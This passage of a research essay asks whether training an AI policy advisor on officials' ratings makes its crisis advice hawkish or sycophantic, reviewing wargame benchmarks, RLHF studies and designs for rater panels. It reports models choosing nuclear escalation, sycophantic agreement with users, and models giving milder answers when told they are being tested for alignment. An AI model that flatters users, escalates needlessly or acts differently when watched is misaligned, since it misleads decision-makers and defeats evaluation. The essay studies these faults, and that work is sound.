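If the ratings rewarded both toughness and sycophancy, the two effects would cancel out for a dovish user, who would get balanced advice and might conclude that the advisor was sound. A tester should therefore put the same crisis to the advisor several times, as a hawk, as a dove and as someone with no stated view. The answers to the user with no stated view would show the lean towards toughness, and the difference between the answers to the hawk and the dove would show the sycophancy.

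If nearly all the officials who asked questions during training were hawks, the advisor's treatment of its first dovish user would depend on how it generalised from them. The risk of sycophancy may be greater when officials rate answers to their own questions, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture.

An advisor can also adapt to its user without any training on officials' ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked 14 existing models questions designed to invite agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A profile that matched the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Models also agreed more with users who seemed closed to disagreement. An advisor that knew an official's job and past questions might therefore give a hawk hawkish advice even if its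 developer had never used officials' ratings. To isolate the effect of the ratings, a researcher would have to remove such profiles or give the same ones to a copy of the model trained without officials' ratings.

### Tough wording or tough recommendations?

There is better evidence that raters like confident prose than that they like tough policies, so an advisor may learn confident wording first. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked people to judge the answers without seeing those instructions. The raters missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score at 0.68, although this may be because better answers sound more confident. In Sharma and colleagues' chart of what raters preferred, an authoritative tone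 comes directly after matching the user's beliefs.

Reward models have a similar bias towards confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer included this phrase and the wrong one did not, the models' accuracy in picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they admitted doubt. A reward model could therefore mark down a memo for honestly stating that nobody knows why the rival seized the ship.

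There is some evidence that training passes this preference on to models. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers were of equal quality. They call the finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

Shapira and colleagues' formula also gives an idea of how much rewarding assertive wording could lead to tougher recommendations. Suppose that, before training, 80 per cent of an advisor's tough memos are assertive, compared with 40 per cent of its mild ones. Suppose also that officials don't care which course a memo recommends, but prefer assertive wording 60 per cent of the time. As training made assertive memos more common, the share recommending the tougher course would rise from 50 per cent to 63 per cent at pressure 5.

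The share of tough advice would soon level off at about 67 per cent, because once nearly every memo was assertive, there would be nothing more to gain from tone. If officials rewarded the tougher course itself, the share would keep climbing towards 100 per cent. A developer could separate the two causes by writing each memo in four versions, with a tough or a mild course in assertive or cautious wording, and comparing the scores. Shapira and colleagues' measurements lack such a control, and they acknowledge that their reward models may have been responding partly to the more encouraging style of the answers that agreed with the user.

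The distinction also affects how easily a developer could correct the fault. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced a reward model's penalty for hedged wording by removing one direction from the model's internal activity, without noticeably harming its overall accuracy. The same method failed on sycophancy, because removing the bias towards users' wrong answers also reduced agreement when users were right. Nobody appears to have tried to remove a bias towards tough recommendations, but it might be just as hard, since the reward model has to recognise when force is the better course.

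Tough wording can be dangerous even when the recommendation is mild. An advisor might recommend private talks about the seized ship and also draft a statement for the leader to read on television. If it was trained to avoid hedging, it might replace the vague warnings leaders usually prefer with a promise to send warships unless the rival releases the ship by Friday.

A leader who read out that promise would turn a stylistic choice into a threat, and could face an audience cost for backing down. If the rival still held the ship after Friday, officials would have a political reason to prefer the memo that recommended sending the fleet. Their ratings of that memo could then help train the next version of the advisor.

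## Do current AI models give hawkish advice, and is approval the cause?

AI models readily choose force in some simulated crises, but the same model can look restrained in one test and violent in another. None of the tests shows that approval made a model hawkish. As far as the public record shows, no developer had trained any of the tested models on officials' ratings of advice, so their hawkishness probably has some other source.

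### How often models choose force

The newest test, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026), asked 20 models to act as a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as high or low. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times, on a scale from 0 (definitely do not start the war) to 100 (definitely start it). The average answer was 20.7, which is fairly low, though many people would put the right answer for such a war close to zero.

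The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI released *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* in August 2026. It comes closer to the work of an advisor because it asks a model to recommend a course of action to a state. In its 76 escalation scenarios, the model can recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Recommendations of nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of these were threats. Each of the eight models recommended using a nuclear weapon in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

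Models used nuclear weapons far more often when they played leaders in a continuing crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games between rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, not necessarily the same one, from a list running from surrender to full nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for limited strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Models reached full nuclear war three times, but two of those resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one.

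GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, but in fewer than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers. Some of this gap arises because a game gives the model many chances to use a weapon, while a benchmark question gives it only one. But a 2 per cent chance each turn would produce nuclear use in only about 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, the average length in Payne's study. The rest must come from other differences between the studies, such as a rival that keeps escalating.

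It is hard to call any of these figures hawkish without knowing what people would have chosen. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with graduate students in four simulations, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. The models received the same briefings and lists of actions as the students. They chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions, but in only 16 to 33 per cent of second-round decisions. Students and models alike chose more severe actions in the second round. Gemini's and Claude's choices became much more severe, while ChatGPT's changed less and the students' stayed in the middle of the range.

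The models' explanations, however, focused on cooperation, stability and reducing risk, and contained little adversarial reasoning. Someone who judged the models by these explanations could easily have missed that their actions were getting tougher.

Students are a poor substitute for officials, but a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* summarises the study as finding that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. Even if models are more aggressive than experts, that would not show that the models were rewarded for toughness regardless of merit, because the experts could be too cautious. None of these studies compares recommendations of known, equal quality.

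### How the answers vary

How hawkish the advice is depends heavily on the model. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, now fairly old, on 400 scenarios. Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The small Llama model also chose force much more often than the larger one. Models also differ in how they conduct simulated wars. In 90 simulated conflicts, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

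A model's restraint on one subject may not extend to another. In the nuclear benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Each of the eight models advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 99 per cent of answers.

The advice also depends on which state receives it, though the two CSIS benchmarks seem to conflict on how. In 2025, when the only choices were to use force or not, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. In the 2026 benchmark, the United States had the lowest average rate of nuclear recommendations, at about 10 per cent, and North Korea had the highest, at 31 per cent. The later study covers newer models and counts only nuclear options, so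 both results could be right. A model might readily recommend sending American troops abroad but recommend nuclear threats only to states known for making them. Some of that would be sensible advice, since states have different military doctrines.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the facts of the crisis. Chupilkin repeated his whole experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt. The average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models in the original experiment, but after the sentence was added, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12, mainly because success and domestic support mattered less. An agency that tells an advisor it is being tested for safety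 could therefore see milder advice than its officials would later get.

Models often change their advice even when the wording of the question stays the same. In the nuclear benchmark, every model answered every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78 per cent of its nuclear recommendations came on questions where it also gave non-nuclear answers. Two officials who asked DeepSeek about the same crisis might get opposite advice, and each might assume the model would give that advice every time.

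If much of the escalation comes from unstable answers, making a model less random should reduce it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes a test of this by two researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations, who ran a simulated crisis with a small model, Mistral 7B, and scored its actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. A model's temperature controls how often it picks less probable words. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33.

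The researchers also changed what the model had to write before choosing its actions. At first it wrote private thoughts about its situation. When they asked it to write about ways to de-escalate instead, the score fell by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and nuclear strikes stopped. A summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent. The study covers one model and ten runs of each version, and it did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so some low scores may include cases in which the model gave up too much. But because the model was the same throughout, differences of this size between two other models could come from their settings and prompts rather than their training.

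### Explanations other than approval

#### Training text

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that the text that models learn from before preference training may favour escalation, because scholars of international relations have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they subside. They did not test the idea.

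Training text could also explain why advice differs by country. In a sample of answers that the nuclear benchmark's researchers examined closely, 25 per cent of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The models presumably learned about that policy from text, but this doesn't show that text determined their recommendations. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a summary for policymakers of the 2025 benchmark, states that the differences between countries reflect the training data. The paper it summarises says only that they could, and that paper's researchers had no access to the data.

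Changing the language of a prompt is a rough way to change which text a model draws on. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether a language's cultural associations can strengthen restraint. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Differences between Japanese and English text could explain this, given Japan's history with nuclear weapons. But safety training also works unevenly across languages, so the result doesn't show whether the text or the later training caused the difference.

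#### The rules of the game

Some games make force attractive. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave pairs of models two choices, to attack or do nothing, and told them that the best result was to attack while the other side did nothing. The worst was to do nothing while the other side attacked. Four models played 20 games under each set of rules:

| Rules | Games that ended in war |
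|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Every row used the same models, so the rules alone moved the rate of war from 42.5 to 100 per cent. Payne found a similar pattern with deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may account for part of the change.

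The answer options also affect how hawkish a model appears. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was not to use it, but mostly chose a threat when that was also an option. A similar problem affects the finding that GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers put three of the arms-control questions to all eight models again, with "None of the above" as an added option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the apparent refusals may therefore have been attempts to bargain.

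#### The assigned role

In many of these tests, researchers tell the model what kind of leader or country to play. Payne gave one state a leader with a high tolerance for risk, and Rivera and colleagues told some models that their country wanted to change the world order. Such instructions appear in the models' reasoning. In Payne's game between two copies of Claude, one copy justified a nuclear threat by citing its role as the aggressor and the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again. The other, playing a declining power, wrote, "I cannot afford to appear weak in the face of nuclear pressure."

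That sentence sounds like the fear of looking weak that officials might pass on to an advisor through their ratings, but a simpler explanation is that the model was playing a president, and a convincing president talks about resolve. In the two CSIS benchmarks, models recommend actions to a state, as an advisor would, so the results are better evidence about advice than games in which the model is the leader.

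#### A user who seems to want force

An advisor might also recommend force because the official asking seems to favour it. In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) examines this danger in military AI and argues that developers can never completely remove sycophancy at the design stage. The crisis tests provide little evidence about this danger because their prompts rarely include a user with an opinion. For the same reason, sycophancy towards a hawkish user cannot explain most of the models' choices to use force in those tests.

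A few of the tests do include hints about what the reader wants. Chupilkin's sentence about human values made models milder. In the nuclear benchmark, the researchers added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1, while the other five models showed no significant change. The models may have been responding to the greater danger or to the hint that somebody was considering a strike. Researchers could tell which by putting the same crisis to a model while posing first as a hawk and then as a dove, as in the sycophancy test described earlier.

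#### Public opinion in the prompt

In Chupilkin's test, the newest, high domestic support moved the models' answers toward starting a war about half as much as a high chance of success did. Politicians and officers in the public-opinion experiments responded to voters in the same direction. If an advisor trained on officials' ratings recommended popular wars more often than unpopular ones, a researcher could therefore mistakenly blame the ratings for a tendency that models already show without such training.

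### Models before and after preference training

Payne thinks preference training explains some of the behaviour he saw, specifically the restraint. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to hold back even when it was losing. Payne suggests that the model had learned to avoid escalation because human raters rewarded diplomatic language and marked down aggression. On this account, a deadline that made defeat certain could overcome the training without erasing it. Even then, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets, and it never deliberately chose full nuclear war. Payne concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this explanation, because the company has not published the details of the model's training.

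A better test would compare one model before and after preference training. The wargame that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024 appears to be the only published crisis test that comes close. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All of the five models except GPT-4-Base had gone through preference training. These are the results of ten simulations per model in the scenario that began without a conflict. The score uses the scale that the Mistral study later borrowed.

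| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear strikes | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |

In a simulation, GPT-4-Base ordered a nuclear strike in about one of every 14 actions, while GPT-4 ordered none. The gap was similar when the simulation began with an invasion or a cyberattack. This is good evidence that a model can be violent without training on approval. It also suggests that the training GPT-4 received from ordinary raters, or something that came with it, made it less violent.

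That second conclusion is much less secure. GPT-4-Base also lacked training in following instructions, so some of its strikes may reflect poor handling of the task. It once justified a nuclear attack by saying that many countries have such weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers also had to leave the record of past actions out of its prompt because it could not take in as much text as the other models, though they checked the effect of changes to the prompt and found no significant difference. Developers had also used preference training partly to make models less harmful. If raters marked violent answers down to follow a company's guidelines, the result reflects those guidelines more than the raters' own views on foreign policy.

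GPT-3.5 had preference training but still scored slightly higher than the base model, GPT-4-Base. The published counts of actions imply that nuclear strikes supplied more than half of GPT-4-Base's score but only about 3 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Most of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing and nonviolent hostile acts. Preference training could therefore have suppressed the most shocking actions while leaving the model generally ready to confront other countries. An advisor with that pattern would rarely suggest a nuclear strike, but might regularly recommend sending warships through the strait.

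Researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations chose Mistral 7B partly because it had not had RLHF, and they expected it to escalate quickly. But its average of 6.37 was lower than GPT-4's 9.8 in the same opening scenario. The researchers had simplified the wargame, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, but a model without RLHF is clearly not always violent.

If ordinary raters did make GPT-4 milder, then preference training doesn't inherently make models tougher, and its effect must depend on what the raters reward. This wouldn't show that officials reward something different, since they might have made the model milder too.

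### One model, two groups of raters

The most direct way to test whether approval causes hawkish advice is to train copies of the same base model on different groups' ratings. Researchers would first teach the model to follow instructions, using examples that contain no advice on crises, which would avoid the main flaw in the comparison with GPT-4-Base. They would then keep one copy unchanged, train a second on the ratings of serving officials, and train a third on the ratings of civilians who face no political risk from rating.

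Both groups would judge the same quality-matched pairs of memos. The 200 officials in the ratings experiment described earlier would each judge 20 pairs, giving 4,000 comparisons, and civilians would need to supply the same number. The researchers would train the two copies with identical settings and repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

All three copies would then advise on crises that were not in the training data. The researchers should ask for advice instead of assigning the role of a leader, and their prompts should not hint at the user's opinion or mention a test. They would vary the state receiving the advice and ask each question many times. They should also collect free-form memos, because a fixed list of options can turn a conditional offer into a refusal. People who did not know which copy wrote each memo would judge how tough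 its recommendation was.

Suppose the untrained copy recommends the tougher course 50 per cent of the time. If the copy trained on civilians' ratings stays at 50 and the copy trained on officials' ratings rises to 65, the difference must come from who did the rating, because everything else is the same. If both rise to 65, the cause is something the two groups share, such as a liking for assertive prose that the matching failed to remove. If both fall to 35, officials' approval makes a model less hawkish, and the conjecture is wrong, at least for those officials and crises.

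A gap between the copies would not explain why officials rate differently. They know more than most civilians about military force, and they may have been more hawkish before they joined the government. To separate these causes from fear of blame, researchers could train one copy on the anonymous ratings from the ratings experiment and another on the ratings given under congressional review. Any consistent difference between those copies would come from the prospect of review.

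The effect could be hard to detect, since the experiment that tracked sycophancy during training found a shift of only about 3 points. To get a margin of error of 3 points, researchers would need answers from each copy on about 2,100 independent crises. The nuclear benchmark has 76 escalation scenarios, so the margin would be about 16 points if each copy answered each one once. Giving both copies the same crises many times would narrow the margin, because differences between the crises would cancel out.

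If the copies gave the same advice, the researchers would need to check whether the training had been strong enough to change anything. They could do this by training another copy on artificial ratings that favour the tougher memo in exactly 60 per cent of pairs. If that copy became more hawkish and the copy trained on officials' ratings did not, officials' approval would probably not be a cause. If neither changed, the experiment would have been too weak to show whether approval is a cause.

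## Would different raters or rating conditions remove the lean?

If officials' ratings did make an AI advisor more hawkish, a developer could keep using human ratings but change who gives them or how. Each change deals with only one cause of the lean. Private ratings, for instance, would reduce raters' fear of blame but not change their views. Adding outside raters would dilute those views, but outsiders know less about the subject. No one appears to have tried any of these changes on security advice, so the evidence comes from ordinary chatbots and from other institutions, chiefly the US Federal Reserve.

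### Rating answers to one's own questions

When an official asks an advisor about the stopped merchant ship, either that official or somebody else could rate the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who asked does the rating. People may favour an answer because it matches what they already believe, and someone whose question contains a mistake usually believes the mistake, which another rater is less likely to share.

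Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. The thumbs-up data behind the GPT-4o update came from people rating answers to their own questions, but OpenAI reported no comparison with independent raters. The three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined come closer to a test. Voters on the chatbot-comparison website rate answers to questions they asked themselves, while crowdworkers in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used chose answers as if they had written the requests. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, agreeable answers had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points on the website and 3.4 among the crowdworkers.

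That fits the conjecture, but other results don't. Across all kinds of claims, answers that agreed when they shouldn't have had a slightly larger advantage with the crowdworkers (2.3 points) than with the website's voters (2.0 points). When the website's users made a false claim but seemed open to correction, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of rating one's own question. In a better test, officials would write questions that state a view, and both the author and a colleague would rate the same pairs of answers.

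Even if the conjecture is right, having colleagues swap questions would mainly reduce sycophancy. A colleague from the same office may be just as hawkish as the person who asked, and so still reward toughness. Swapping might reduce the fear of blame a little, because the official who asked must act on the advice and may have to answer for it, while the colleague doesn't. Swapping would help most in an office where hawks ask nearly all the questions, because sycophancy there would produce hawkish advice.

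### Mixed panels

A developer could also combine officials' ratings with those of people who lean the other way. Suppose officials choose the tougher of two quality-matched memos 60 per cent of the time, and a group of outsiders chooses it 45 per cent of the time. If each group supplies half the ratings, the pooled rate is 52.5 per cent and the reward gap falls from 0.405 to 0.10. An advisor that started at 50 per cent would then give tough advice 62 per cent of the time at pressure 5, instead of 88. Other mixtures give very different results:

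| Officials' share of the ratings | Tougher memo chosen | Tough advice after training at pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 88% |
| Two-thirds | 55% | 73% |
| Half | 52.5% | 62% |
| One-third | 50% | 50% |
| None | 45% | 27% |

Whoever picks the panel therefore has much control over the advice. An agency that liked tough advice could fill most of the places with its own staff and still call the panel mixed, and a supplier worried about its next contract would have little reason to object. In this example, equal numbers of officials and outsiders would still leave a noticeable lean, even though the split would look fair. The developer would do better to set the proportions by measuring how each group rates matched pairs, and to fix that rule before anyone sees what advice it produces.

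Adding more officials from the same office would not remove the lean, because a lean they all share stays the same size however many of them there are. Sharing working conditions also reduces how much information the raters provide. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings within a group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

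A broader panel may have a weaker lean. In the five-country dataset, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 1.5 points, compared with 8.6 on the website and 10.6 among the crowdworkers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting more representative raters, although differences in the questions and instructions could also explain the smaller advantage.

However, a balanced average can hide large leans on particular subjects. The American raters in the five-country dataset preferred more agreeable answers by 10.1 points when the user had made a false factual claim, but less agreeable answers by 14.2 points when the user had made a debatable claim about themselves. A panel rating security advice could likewise favor memos that are too tough on naval disputes and too mild on terrorism, and still choose the tougher memo half the time overall.

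Secrecy makes this more likely. Outsiders without a security clearance could rate only unclassified cases, so only officials would rate the classified ones. The two groups' leans would then apply to different crises instead of cancelling out, and the advisor could learn to be toughest on the subjects that matter most.

Outsiders may also know too little to judge the advice. People who can't tell whether a blockade is feasible may judge the memo by how assertive it sounds, and in the earlier example a preference for assertive wording was enough by itself to raise tough advice to 63 per cent. A panel of such outsiders might do no better than the half-and-half panel in the table.

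Retired officials and diplomats would know the subject and have less to lose. But they chose the same careers as serving officials, so they may hold similar views. Public opinion may also still influence them after they leave office, since the polls affected answers to the Knesset survey even though most respondents had left parliament.

### Private ratings

Private rating is meant for officials who would choose the milder memo if nobody could blame them for it. The best evidence on how publicity changes what officials say comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its members used to believe that staff erased the meeting tapes after preparing the minutes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the archives held transcripts of all the meetings. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and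 later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they expected secrecy with what they said when they expected publication.

Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage found that members became less likely to dissent from the chairman once they knew the public would read the transcripts. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat followed the 19 members serving at the time of the change. When discussing which policy to adopt, members made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions, but cited 45 per cent more numbers.

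Other things changed in the same years, including how the Fed edited the transcripts, so Hansen and colleagues also compared members with few years at the Fed to those with many, since newcomers have more of a reputation to make. After the change, newcomers used less dissenting language in the policy discussion than their experienced colleagues. But newcomers also talked more about data in the earlier discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, and had more influence on the topics others raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

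If officials who rate memos behave similarly, keeping ratings private would reduce the lean most among junior analysts, who have the most reason to give the rating they think their superiors want. But they might read the memos less carefully if they knew nobody would check their ratings.

A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), gives a stronger reason to doubt that secrecy would help. The study fitted a model of committee voting to the Fed's deliberations from 1970 to 2008 and estimated how often each member recommended the right policy, which the model defines as tightening in a boom and loosening in a recession. Publicity made recommendations worse in booms but better in recessions, and its overall effect was positive.

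The main reason was that members held back their own policy biases to seem competent and unbiased. A hawkish official might likewise rate memos more evenly if others could see the ratings. In that case, making the ratings private would increase the lean. Publicity might also affect groups of officials differently. At the Fed, it made the governors in Washington conform more and the presidents of the regional banks conform less.

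These estimates depend on the model's assumption that members want outsiders to see them as experts. That is reasonable for the Fed, where economists can later compare an interest-rate decision with what the economy did. But a congressional committee investigating the seizure of a second ship might care more about who had been soft on the rival. An agency deciding whether to hide its ratings would therefore need to know who was likely to read them, because publicity should make ratings fairer if readers want accuracy but tougher if they want toughness.

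The agency would also have to convince officials that their ratings would stay private. The Fed's members wrongly believed for years that their words were secret. Officials who remember that, or who have noticed House Democrats asking for records of the president's AI use, may assume that any rating with a name attached could become public. Leaving names out of the record would be more convincing, but then the agency couldn't tell which offices were causing a lean. It could record the office without the person, as long as the office was large enough that a rating couldn't be traced to any one member.

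Even if officials believed the promise, privacy would not change their sincere views or correct their errors of judgement. Suppose fear of exposure caused half of the officials' lean, and privacy removed that half. They would still choose the tougher memo 55 per cent of the time, which at pressure 5 would make 73 per cent of the advisor's advice tough.

### Separate questions

A rating form could ask officials separately whether each memo reports the evidence accurately, how likely its proposal is to work, and whether they would recommend that proposal, instead of asking them to pick the better memo. The developer could then train the advisor mainly on the first two answers. This should help with officials who recognise good analysis but mark a memo down because they dislike its conclusion or would not want to defend it.

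Research on accountability offers some support. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they expect to explain how they reached a judgement than when they expect to answer for its outcome. The effect is most likely when people know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain how they reached it, and don't know what their audience thinks. An official who has to explain why a memo's evidence is sound has less reason to worry about how its recommendation would look after a failure.

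People can also value an argument whose conclusion differs from their own. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants read advice on dilemmas. They favoured an advisor that reasoned from their values but recommended a decision other than the one those values supported. A hawkish official might similarly give high marks to a memo that recommended talks as the best way to keep the rival from seizing more ships.

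The same result also points to a weakness in asking raters about reasoning. The participants liked reasoning that started from their own values, which is different from liking sound reasoning. If hawkish officials rated a memo's analysis more highly because it stressed resolve, the lean would remain even if the question never mentioned the recommendation.

Trained raters can at least answer separate questions fairly consistently. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators read 48 chatbot conversations and judged separately whether the user had given a cue, whether the answer had shifted to match it, and whether the shift had made the answer worse. Pairs of annotators agreed on 81 to 88 per cent of judgements, depending on the question. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.72, with the highest for whether the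 answer had become worse. Two of the annotators had helped write the paper, so officials in a hurry would probably agree less. Agreement also wouldn't rule out a shared lean, because three hawkish raters could all agree.

The wording of the questions could also introduce a lean. In their training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views," and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." The copy trained to be supportive agreed with users inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than the copy trained towards the opposite value. Asking officials whether a memo "shows resolve" or "protects national interests" could similarly reward toughness, even if nobody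 intended it.

The lean also depends on how the developer combines officials' answers. Suppose officials rate two matched memos the same on evidence and forecasts but favour the tougher recommendation 60 per cent of the time. If the developer weights each question equally, the reward gap falls to a third of its original size, about 0.135, and the advisor gives tough advice 66 per cent of the time at pressure 5. Leaving out the recommendation question would remove the gap only if officials' preference for the tougher course did not affect their other answers.

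It is most likely to affect the forecasts. An official who distrusts everything the rival offers will expect talks to fail, and will honestly say so. Forecasts do have an advantage over recommendations, because later events can show how accurate the forecasts were.

### Hidden test pairs

A developer could check whether any of these changes had worked by mixing quality-matched pairs into officials' ordinary rating tasks. Regular testing would show how large the lean was and whether it was growing. It would also show the developer which office's ratings to use less, or which question on the form to rewrite, though the testing itself would not remove the lean.

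The audit would need many pairs. With 100 independent choices, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a result of 60 per cent could be chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 400 choices. Detecting the half-and-half panel's lean of 2.5 points would take more than 1,500, and more still if officials in the same office tend to choose alike.

People are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, as one would expect if people picked their real favourite about four times in five. Choices were less consistent when participants had found one answer only slightly better, and comparisons between matched memos are designed to be close. An agency could therefore use an audit to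 judge an office but not an individual, whose few test pairs would provide almost no evidence. That would make it easier to leave names out of the record.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a different problem, in which the rater's state of mind affects the rating. They suggest that people under prolonged strain, such as those who label disturbing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They plan to give each model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and check whether the answers are unusually soothing only when the user is distressed. They have no results yet, and they acknowledge that an audit of models' answers could not show that the raters' state was the cause. Researchers would need records of individual raters or a controlled experiment to show that.

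The proposal concerns comfort, but officials' states of mind could also affect how often they choose tough memos. Suppose that for some weeks after an attack, officials choose the tougher memo 65 per cent of the time instead of 50, and a fifth of all ratings come from those weeks. The overall rate would be 53 per cent, enough to make the advisor give tough advice 65 per cent of the time at pressure 5. It would continue to do so long after the officials had calmed down.

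Dated test pairs could reveal such a change, although officials may have good reason to become tougher towards whoever carried out the attack. The audit should therefore include crises unrelated to the attack, such as a fishing dispute with a friendly country. If officials also became tougher in those crises, the attack probably changed their mood and not just their information.

The audit would miss some leans. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if developers test a reward model on ratings from the same people who trained it, a bias those people share will look like accuracy. The same could happen if hawkish officials decided which test memos were equal in quality, because they might overlook weaknesses in the tougher ones. People from outside the office would have to match the pairs, and even then the audit could not detect a lean smaller than their matching errors.

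Test pairs about invented crises would also miss any lean that appears only when officials rate answers to their own questions. One way to detect it would be to have the advisor sometimes write both a tough and a mild answer to an official's real question and let the official choose. Nobody would have time to check beforehand that the two were equally good, but a panel could check afterwards and discard the pairs that weren't.

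## Could scoring results or correcting the reward work better?

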